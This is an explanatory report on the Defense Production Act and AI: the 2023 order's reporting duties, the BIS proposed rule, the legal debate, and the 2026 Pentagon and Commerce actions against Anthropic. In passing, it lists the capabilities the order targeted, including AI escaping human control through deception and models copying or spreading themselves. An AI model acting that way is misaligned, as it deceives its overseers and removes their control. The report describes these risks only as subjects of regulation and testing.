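# US federal crisis powers over AI: the Defense Production Act and plans for responding to AI incidents

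## What the Defense Production Act allows and how the 2023 AI order used it

The Defense Production Act (the Act) is a US law that lets the president direct, fund and question private industry for the national defense. Congress passed it in September 1950, in the first months of the Korean War, and presidents have since used it for purposes as different as missile production and baby formula deliveries. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden used it in Executive Order 14110 to require developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models to report to the government on their training, security and safety tests. Republican officials and some industry groups called this an overreach, and President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. In 2026, his administration threatened to use a stronger part of the Act against an AI company. The federal government has also begun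 to plan how it would respond to AI incidents, such as a cyberattack carried out with AI or a system that its operators cannot readily stop.

An executive order is a numbered, written instruction from the president to executive branch departments and agencies. Congress does not vote on it, and a later president can revoke it with another order. An order can bind private companies only if it rests on authority the president already holds under the Constitution or a statute. Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), opens by citing both kinds of authority in general terms. It cites the Defense Production Act for AI developers' duty to report, so the legal strength of that duty depends on what the Act permits.

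### The Act and its surviving powers

Congress modeled the Act on the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, which had given the government broad control over industry during the Second World War. The original Act let President Truman requisition property, ration consumer goods, fix wages and prices, and force the settlement of some labor disputes (Neenan and Nicastro, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, 2023). Congress let the four titles that held those powers lapse in 1953, so only Titles I, III and VII of the original seven remain.

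Every major power in the Act depends on the phrase "national defense". In 1950 this meant the activities of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and any other agency substantially concerned with defense. Congress has since widened the definition to cover military and energy production or construction, military or critical infrastructure aid to foreign nations, homeland security, stockpiling, space "and any directly related activity". Homeland security and infrastructure aid to other countries were added only in 2009. The definition also includes emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster-relief law, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. The government has accordingly used the Defense Production Act after hurricanes and, in 2001, to get natural gas to utilities facing blackouts.

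Title I contains the priorities power and the allocations power. Under the priorities power, the president can make a company accept a government order and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. An agency does this by rating the contract. A "DO" rating puts the order ahead of all unrated work, and a "DX" rating, which few programs receive, puts it ahead of DO orders as well. The company is not liable for what it does to comply, such as delivering late to another customer. Most uses are routine. The Pentagon rates virtually every eligible contract for industrial goods. The best-known recent use was during the COVID-19 pandemic. Federal health and emergency agencies used the power to make companies produce ventilators and N95 masks on a government timetable, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey of the legal tools for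 overseeing advanced AI.

The allocations power goes further, letting the president control how materials, services and facilities are distributed, "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary for the national defense. It grew out of wartime programs that divided scarce metals among factories. Neenan and Nicastro report that no president has taken an allocation action since the end of the Cold War, though the power still underpins the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, a program dating from 1951 in which airlines set aside aircraft for military use in a crisis.

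The president cannot use Title I for employment contracts, or to control wages or prices without a joint resolution of Congress. Title I does not require a declared emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that a bill now before the House would let the president give contracts priority ratings only to deal with a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026.

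Title III authorizes the government to use loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies, rather than commands, to expand production of goods needed for national defense. In October 2026, for example, the administration announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the administration's recent energy awards draw on $1 billion that Congress set aside in July 2025.

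Title VII contains the Act's remaining provisions, two of which matter for AI. Section 705 lets the president demand information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony, as far as this is necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act. Congress specified that this power extends to studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls, carries out most of these studies as mandatory surveys. BIS surveyed the US AI sector in 1994, and in November 2026 it and the Pentagon began a survey of about 500 manufacturers on what holds back 3D printing for the military (Newsroom America, *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers*, 2026). These surveys are normally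 conducted once per industry, without continuing reporting.

Under section 708, competitors can make a voluntary agreement, with the president's approval, to help provide for the national defense. They then have a defense against antitrust suits over anything they do to carry it out. Roque (2026), in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*, quotes a senior Pentagon official who wants suppliers to use such agreements to solve supply-chain problems together, or "essentially collude". According to the Institute for Law & AI, rival AI laboratories could also use section 708 to share warnings about dangerous capabilities, do joint safety research or even agree on a pace for larger training runs, all of which antitrust law might otherwise discourage.

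Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which it has done more than 50 times. It lapsed in October 2025, and Congress revived it the next month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Section 708 is permanent, but Section 705 and the main powers of Titles I and III appear to expire on December 11, 2026. That date comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the August draft of part of a stopgap funding law. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the president signed the stopgap in early September. Agencies have continued to act as if the Act were in force. In the first week of December, the Interior Department issued its own rules for rated orders and allocations in *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026).

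### What section 4.2 of the order required

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. It cited the Act without naming a provision, but its wording pointed to section 705, the power to collect information, and BIS later confirmed that it was using that section. The order did not use the priorities power to tell a developer what to build, or the allocations power to decide who could have chips.

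The main duty fell on companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model", or showed an intent to develop one. The order defined this as an AI model that meets all of the following conditions:

- it learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (that is, without humans labeling each example);
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model;
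- it is useful across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and escaping human control through deception. A model with safeguards still met the definition, so a developer could not avoid reporting by training its model to refuse dangerous requests.

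These companies had to report three kinds of information on an ongoing basis. The first was what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it, physically and online, against sophisticated attackers. The second was who owned and possessed the model weights, and how the company guarded them. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. The third was the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model or try to draw harmful behavior out of it, and what the company had done in response.

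The order told the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance for red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop or obtain, whether it could find and exploit software flaws, whether it could use software or other tools to affect events online or in the physical world, and whether it could copy or spread itself. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run such tests or get permission before releasing a model. A developer that found an alarming result had to report it, but the order required no further action.

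A separate duty applied to anyone, company or individual, who acquired, developed or possessed a "large-scale computing cluster", meaning a large group of connected machines able to train AI. The owner had to report that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. (Other parts of section 4.2 told Commerce to propose rules under which US cloud companies would report foreign customers training large models. Those rested on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.)

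The order left Commerce to set the technical conditions for reporting and supplied interim ones based on computing power, because nobody can say exactly what a model will be able to do before it exists. The interim conditions covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. They also covered any computing cluster that was housed in one data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

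The thresholds for models and clusters fit together. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, reaches the model threshold in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about 11.6 days. Real training never keeps every chip fully busy. At 40% utilization the same run takes 2.5 million seconds, about 29 days. So the cluster threshold picked out machines that could produce a reportable model in roughly a month. Smaller machines could get there too, only more slowly: a cluster with 30% of the threshold capacity would need about 96 days at the same utilization. Its owner would then have had to report the model but not the cluster. For biological models the size of the cluster hardly matters, because a cluster at the threshold passes 10^23 operations in under 17 minutes at full speed.

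### The survey of January 2024 and the proposed rule

On January 26, 2024, two days before Commerce's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. The public learned of it three days later. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, quoted Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, who said that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies had to "meet that bar". This overstated the requirement, because Section 4.2 set no bar for safety and the companies did not yet have a common standard for the tests.

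In September 2024 BIS proposed to turn the one-time survey into a standing reporting requirement. Its proposal, the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), also gave the fullest official explanation of why section 705 covered AI. BIS argued that makers of military equipment, intelligence sensors and cybersecurity software were already building AI models into their products. It said the government therefore needed to know how many US companies could supply the most capable models, how reliable those models were, and how well their developers protected them from attack. BIS also said the government needed to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons. The argument that the order was unlawful depends largely on whether this link to defense production is close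 enough.

The system would have required a company to email BIS every quarter, on the fifteenth of January, April, July and October, if it was carrying out a reportable training run or acquiring a reportable cluster, or planned to within six months. BIS would send back questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

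BIS kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for training runs and left biological models to a separate survey. For clusters, it kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second but raised the network requirement from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude some systems with slower networks. It also broadened the definition by dropping the requirement that the machines be in a single data center, so a company could no longer avoid it by splitting a fast, connected cluster between buildings.

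The questions would have covered more than the order required. BIS added a fourth subject to the three in section 4.2, covering other information about the safety and reliability of models, or about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". BIS listed this among the things the order required, but the order contains no such item. BIS also reserved the right to ask about matters outside all four subjects.

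The reporting requirements would have affected few companies. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and noted that the computing threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one employee. Under section 705, willful noncompliance is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine was too small to matter to companies of this size, so the deterrent was the threat of prosecution.

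The government has published little about what it received. BIS said in the proposal that it had collected information through the January survey and mentioned companies that had completed it, so at least some reports came in. It did not publish how many companies answered, which ones, or what they disclosed about their models. Section 705 forbids the release of such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the survey revealed any dangerous capabilities that the government did not already know about.

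The quarterly system seems never to have started. The public comment period on the proposal closed on October 11, 2024, and no final rule is known to have been issued in the 101 days before President Trump revoked the order the proposal was based on.

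## The argument that the order exceeded the president's power

Republicans in Congress began to question the legal basis of section 4.2 soon after President Biden signed the order. At a hearing in December 2023, Rep. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said its broad scope "moves us into a permission based approval process", Axios reported. In February 2024, 20 state attorneys general, led by Sean Reyes of Utah, objected in a letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. They argued that the Act lets the president order the production of materials for military defense, but does not let him supervise the development of a new technology or act as its gatekeeper, according to a Utah Attorney General press release.

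A House subcommittee considered the question at a hearing on March 21, 2024, recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Rep. Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the hearing, called this use of the Act "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal". Three of the four witnesses, all from groups that favor light regulation, broadly agreed with her. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said the order turned a law meant to encourage production into a regulatory edict. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute objected that the president had acted while Congress was still debating what to do.

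Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argued that the Act did not authorize section 4.2. He said that American industry was in no danger of failing to supply AI, since the United States led the world in it, and that the reporting duty would not increase the supply anyway. He also said that the president could not use the Act to skip ahead of Congress, which was then considering 28 AI bills. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025) gave the most detailed legal version of the argument. It was a brief published in January 2025 for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University.

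Some critics described a stricter order than the one Biden signed. The attorneys general objected to mandatory testing, Huddleston said developers had to submit to "government-run red teaming", and Mace said companies had to share their secrets "on a daily basis". Section 4.2 required none of these, so the legal question is only whether the president could compel companies to report.

### Production and regulation

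The attorneys general wrote that the order was "about regulating technological development, not about encouraging the production of anything". When Rep. Tim Burchett asked at the hearing what goods the order directed companies to produce, Chilson answered, "Documents containing highly sensitive commercial and cybersecurity information."

That is a fair description of the order, but it also describes every survey BIS conducts under section 705, which grants a power to collect information, separate from the powers to direct or fund production. Burchett also asked whether the government had ever used the Act to extract information rather than encourage production. Thierer and Chilson said they knew of no earlier case, though BIS had surveyed AI itself in 1994. The Institute for Law & AI's survey of legal authorities calls the claim that the Act is only about production "legally dubious".

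Chilson's point that AI was not in short supply has a similar weakness. The government usually surveys an industry to find out whether it has a supply problem, so it cannot need proof of a shortage before asking. BIS made this argument in the Federal Register, saying the reports would help it decide whether the government had to stimulate development of advanced models, or of particular kinds of model that the defense industry lacked.

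Mehra's version is harder to rebut. She accepts that section 705 is broad and gives the president "significant discretion", but says he may demand only information that is necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act, so the information must serve one of the Act's purposes. She cites *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court decision about an order that President Clinton issued under a similarly broad procurement law. The court wanted a clear "nexus", or connection, between the order and the purposes of the statute. Mehra argues that Biden's order fails this test because it rests on vague worries about ethics, bias, disinformation and lost jobs.

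Those worries appear in the order's general statements of purpose, but Section 4.2 aims more narrowly to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. BIS's September 2024 proposal also came closer to what Mehra asks for, because it tied its questions to the use of AI in military products.

The connection is closer for some of the required information than for the rest. How many companies can build advanced models, and how well they guard them, are ordinary questions about industrial capacity. Whether a model helps an amateur make a biological weapon has less to do with supply than with homeland security and critical infrastructure, which the Act's definition of "national defense" also covers. BIS hardly used this argument, and when it quoted the definition, it left out the sentence on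 critical infrastructure. In its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the rule, advised BIS to add critical infrastructure to its reasoning.

### War, emergency and peacetime

Mace's second legal objection was that the new powers had "no logical sunset". She said the Act gives the president extraordinary powers for wars and national emergencies, but the country was not at war, and any emergency AI posed was "not a temporary one". The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, made the same argument to BIS and asked it to withdraw the proposed rule.

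The text of the Act does not support limiting it to wartime. Mehra quotes its statement that critical components and technology should be available to meet defense needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". Presidents have also used the Act to prepare for needs well in advance. Mehra notes that President Reagan used it to direct research on fiber optics and microelectronics for weapons systems. Her objection is therefore narrower than Mace's. She argues that the government must point to an active crisis or a foreseeable, specific threat, and that the dangers of AI were still speculative. Even this standard is demanding for a power to collect information, since one reason to ask about a danger is to learn whether it is real.

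Section 705 expires unless Congress renews it, but Congress has renewed it so regularly that this sunset would have been a weak limit on the reporting duty.

Critics of peacetime surveys can cite President George H. W. Bush, who remarked when Congress reauthorized the Act in 1992 that using section 705 in peacetime to collect data on industry would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. His remark has no legal force, and it may even help defenders of such surveys, because he would have had little reason to worry about them if the section did not allow them.

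### An open-ended duty to report

The objection best supported by the historical record is that the reporting duty had no end date. Instead of the usual one-time survey, the AI rule would have created what BIS called "an ongoing assessment", with questions the agency could change as the technology changed.

Charlie Bullock, who wrote the Institute for Law & AI survey, rejects the arguments about production and emergency but takes this one seriously. He thinks the order was lawful, but calls it an aggressive use of section 705, unusual by historical standards, that raises "potentially troubling issues relating to executive overreach". Bullock wrote in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (October 2024) that nothing in the Act prevents a survey from continuing indefinitely. He quoted Jamie Baker, a former federal judge, who in 2021 had called section 705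 "clearly written" and its authority "strong". Baker had also predicted that using it on AI companies would meet with "challenge and controversy".

The section's wording supports Bullock. It lets the president obtain information "by regulation" as well as by subpoena, and require companies to keep records. Both powers suggest duties that last longer than one questionnaire. But the section's only example of a permitted use is an industry study, and a court might doubt that collecting information indefinitely counts as a study.

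### The major questions doctrine

A court might also have asked whether Congress had granted this power clearly enough. Under the major questions doctrine, judges hesitate to find a very large power in vague or general statutory language. Mehra relies on *West Virginia v. EPA*, the 2022 case in which the Supreme Court rejected a broad reading of the Environmental Protection Agency's power over electricity generation. The Court considered the "history and breadth" of the authority the agency claimed and its "economic and political significance".

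Mehra argues that the AI order could qualify. Companies would have to hire specialists and might release products later, although she has no figure for the cost. She cites the 694 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2024 as evidence of political significance. She concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to agency regulations rather than executive orders, but a final BIS rule would have been an agency regulation.

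The argument is weak on cost. Even if compliance took ten times the 5,000 hours a year that BIS estimated, and each hour cost $200, the total would be $10 million a year, shared by some of the richest companies in the world. The rule also would not have stopped any of them from training or selling a model.

The breadth of the claimed power is a better ground for challenging the order. Mace asked whether the same reasoning would let the government demand sensitive plans from companies in any emerging field. Chilson replied that the order had "no limiting principle". Almost any important technology can be useful to the military, and BIS had reserved the right to ask about subjects beyond those it listed. A court that shared this concern could have upheld a narrower set of questions without striking down the whole reporting duty.

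The link to national security would have helped the government. Mehra explains that the doctrine is less of a threat to laws that give the president discretion where the Constitution already gives him power, such as in foreign affairs. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld President Trump's restrictions on entry from certain countries without raising the doctrine. Mehra expects courts would defer as much if Trump ordered AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. She would also let a president make developers evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses such as cyberattacks, which is more than section 4.2 required. She accepts that the Act can reach AI developers, so her disagreement with Biden's order is largely about its stated purpose and scope.

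The order's defenders at the hearing relied less on the statute than on Congress's failure to act. Rep. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that the Congress then in session had passed 31 laws, half of them to name post offices, and that none of the 28 AI bills had become law. He argued that when one branch of government fails to act on something urgent, the others must. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, described the order as "preparation" that built on years of public consultation and on companies' voluntary commitments. She noted that the Act supported only a small part of the order.

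Even if this is a good reason for a president to use an existing power, it cannot give him a power he lacks. Rep. William Timmons, a Republican, replied with this point at the hearing, while agreeing that Congress should act. The legal defense therefore has to rest on section 705 itself. The Center for AI Policy supported the BIS rule but still urged Congress to authorize it explicitly.

### Spies, start-ups and licensing

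The critics also thought the reporting duty was unwise. Their most practical concern was that the reported information could be stolen. Mace warned that the government would be creating a "target list" for foreign spies, a phrase she took from John Villasenor of Brookings. She pointed out that hackers had broken into Secretary Raimondo's email account in 2023. Section 705 restricts what officials may disclose, but it does not protect the information from hackers.

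Groups that accepted the reporting duty shared this concern, particularly about BIS's plan to use email. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, objected to emailing an encrypted file and then emailing its password separately, because anyone who broke into the inbox could get both. It suggested using a secure portal and storing the data in isolation. These measures would have reduced the risk, but any central collection of these secrets would still have attracted spies.

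The attorneys general also warned, in their letter quoted by Fox News, that the government could use its control over AI "for political ends", for instance by censoring answers that it regarded as disinformation. Section 4.2 gave officials no power over a model's answers. But BIS's definition of red-team testing included tests for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", so companies might have had to report results on politically sensitive subjects. Thierer worried that officials could use such information to pressure a company informally.

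The reporting duty seems unlikely to have deterred new developers. Chilson suggested that companies might keep their models below the reporting threshold or move abroad. But a company with enough computing power to pass the threshold could also afford to fill in a questionnaire. Moving a laboratory abroad would not have been enough to avoid the duty, because the rule covered the foreign branches of US companies. Unless BIS raised the threshold, though, deterrence would have become a greater concern as cheaper computing brought smaller companies over it.

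Finally, critics feared that reporting would lead to licensing. Saif Khan, a senior adviser at the Commerce Department, told McMorris Rodgers's committee that the department did not see reporting as an approval process and that "it's really just an information gathering exercise." His description was accurate, but some supporters hoped more regulation would follow. Bullock called the rule "an important first step in the regulation of frontier models", because officials would learn what to ask and how to interpret the answers.

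A licensing system would still have needed a different legal basis, since section 705 gives no power to forbid anything. In his survey, Bullock considers it unlikely that the government could use the allocations power to reserve scarce chips for developers that met its conditions. He thinks a full licensing system would almost certainly require a new law.

### Industry's response and the absence of a lawsuit

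The companies that would have had to report were much less hostile to the rule than the politicians who defended them. Three large business groups filed comments on the BIS rule on October 11, 2024, and none challenged its legality. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) asked for reports once or twice a year instead of quarterly, and for 60 days rather than 30 to answer questions. SIIA also wanted fewer reports, and asked BIS to collect only records "narrowly tailored" to national defense, which would have helped meet Mehra's objection. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) preferred annual reports and asked BIS to exempt them from freedom-of-information requests. All three groups said that BIS had underestimated the work involved.

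AI developers took a similar position. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for twice-yearly reporting, more time to respond, clearer definitions and secure handling of its data. OpenAI went further, asking BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security and to use it only to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available. Neither company objected to mandatory reporting itself. Both had already promised to share some safety information voluntarily, so the rule would have changed less for them than it might seem.

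This helps explain why no lawsuit against the reporting duty is known to have been filed before Trump revoked the order. Bullock thought a challenge would probably have to come from a company subject to the rule, and no leading developer seemed inclined to bring one. Mehra, writing in the month of the revocation, still discussed court review as a possibility.

No court has ruled on whether the order was lawful. Trump's revocation ended the reporting duty but left section 705 unchanged, and his administration has since threatened to use a more forceful part of the same Act. While the section remains in force, a president could order similar reports again, and a company that objected could raise these arguments in court for the first time. Congress could settle the matter sooner by stating in the Act whether section 705 allows continuing reports.

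## The repeal of 2025 and the powers used in 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025. He did so through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, which canceled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. It gave no separate reason for dropping the AI order. Its stated criticism was general, that the previous administration's practices were unpopular, inflationary, illegal and radical. Three days later, when Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on AI policy, the White House said more specifically that Biden's requirements were unnecessarily burdensome and would stifle private innovation. Neither order explained why section 705 might be too narrow to support the reporting duty.

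The revocation ended the reporting duty and left BIS's proposed quarterly system without a basis. Executive Order 14179 also required officials to review agencies' actions under Biden's order, and to suspend or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI. The Act did not change, so Trump's administration kept the powers in section 705 and Title I.

### The Pentagon's threat to use Title I

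Anthropic had sold its Claude models to the Defense Department under a contract that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company agreed by that Friday.

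Alan Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), published the next day, is the fullest legal analysis of the threat. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought Hegseth was probably relying on Title I. The ordinary priorities power would not have helped, because it only puts the government first in line for a product on sale to everyone, and the Pentagon wanted different terms. For that it needed the broader language of Title I, which lets the president make a company accept a contract and lets him allocate services on conditions he sets.

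Rozenshtein separates two demands the Pentagon might have made. The milder one was for the same model without contractual limits. The government's best argument is that this would leave the product unchanged, since Claude would have the same weights and abilities. Dropping the limits could then be one of the "conditions" the president may attach when he allocates a service. Anthropic's best argument is that the limits are part of the service it sells. It doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them, so the government would be ordering a new product.

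The Act does not clearly say whether the government can order a company to supply something it does not already make. Federal emergency and homeland security officials have assumed that it can. Jamie Baker, the former judge who called section 705 "clearly written", disagrees and thinks such a power "ought to be clearly stated in the law". The major questions doctrine supports his view. Commerce's regulations also let a company reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. But Commerce can override both exceptions, so they would have protected Anthropic only as long as the administration left them in place.

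Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocations language arguably favors the government on this first demand, though he quotes Charlie Bullock's view that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk".

The more extreme demand was for Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the restrictions from the model itself. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could reply that the Act defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item, and that retraining fits the definition. Rozenshtein compares this to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those attempts. The government would have a stronger case here, because the FBI relied on a procedural statute that gave it no power over production, while the Act is meant to compel companies. Anthropic could also argue that choosing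 how to train a model is a form of expression, and that the First Amendment forbids the government from making it express values it rejects. The Supreme Court has not settled this question.

In practice, the two demands might have been hard to separate. A model trained to refuse certain tasks may keep refusing them after the contract changes, and Anthropic would still decide how to train the next version. Even if the Pentagon had won the easier legal argument, it might not have had a model that did everything it wanted.

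No court had to decide any of this. Rozenshtein pointed out that Hegseth did not need to win a lawsuit if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behavior. Despite the threat, Anthropic refused on February 26.

### The supply-chain-risk designation

When the deadline passed on February 27, the administration stopped trying to compel Anthropic and moved to exclude it. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth told the Pentagon to label it a supply-chain risk. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) noted in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* that neither man cited any legal authority. Hegseth also wrote that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026).

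The formal decision came on March 3 and rested on two procurement laws. Section 3252 of the military code covers Defense Department contracts. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 can apply to contracts across the government, as an analysis in Lawfare explains. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned defense contractors that their government customers might tell them not to use Anthropic's products on covered contracts.

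The designation was narrower than Hegseth's post. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, Justice Department lawyers told the court hearing the section 3252 case that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the department, and even as a general tool for writing military software.

Rozenshtein had already noticed a tension between the two approaches. An order under the Act would have treated Claude as too important for the military to do without, while the designation treats it as too risky to use. The Pentagon's explanation was that it could not trust the supplier. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also said that an executive's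 questions to a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad had made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

Because the two laws send disputes to different courts, Anthropic filed two cases, and they have gone in opposite directions. On August 27, 2026, Judge Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco set aside the section 3252 designation. The court found that the designation violated free speech because the government had based it on Anthropic's public comments about safe uses of Claude, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) sided with the Pentagon, arguing that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but the military cannot plan around a critical supplier that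 reserves control over lawful uses.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, because the law concerns a company's conduct rather than its reasons. Anthropic also denied having a remote "kill switch". The court answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using an old one forever. It also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it supported AI regulation.

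Judge Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she read it as covering only deliberate, deceptive subversion, whereas Anthropic had been open about its limits. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of technology companies, saying they now face more uncertainty when they contract with the government.

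On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

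These cases make the question of what Title I allows less urgent for the Pentagon for now, but they do not settle it. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the department can seriously harm a company that refuses its terms without having to prove that the Act covers AI training or contract limits.

### The export letter of June 12

The second episode involved export controls, a power outside the Act. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for "any foreign national", including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the order the first use of export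 controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Commerce did not publish the letter, which Anthropic said cited only "national security authorities". Rozenshtein and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* both concluded that the letter most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS administers that law through regulations that include a "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. The regulations also let BIS tell a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a license for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public comment that a new rule would require.

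BIS has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national. It also said the underlying power targets activities that may help develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials were worried about cyberattacks, which do not obviously fit that description.

The main legal dispute is over what, if anything, Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

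- **The weights.** These are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration had briefly put model weights on the control list, in a rule that Trump's Commerce Department said in May 2025 it would rescind. But customers use Claude over the internet and the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. A control on them would mainly affect foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.
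- **Dangerous answers.** The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Instructions for a cyberattack tool could arguably qualify. That would justify blocking such answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters did not work.
- **Use of the running model.** Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software remotely. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the controls to them.

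The House vote is some evidence that existing law does not cover remote use, though one chamber's wish to clarify a law does not prove what the law already means. The letter, as Anthropic described it, needed either the third reading or strong facts under the second.

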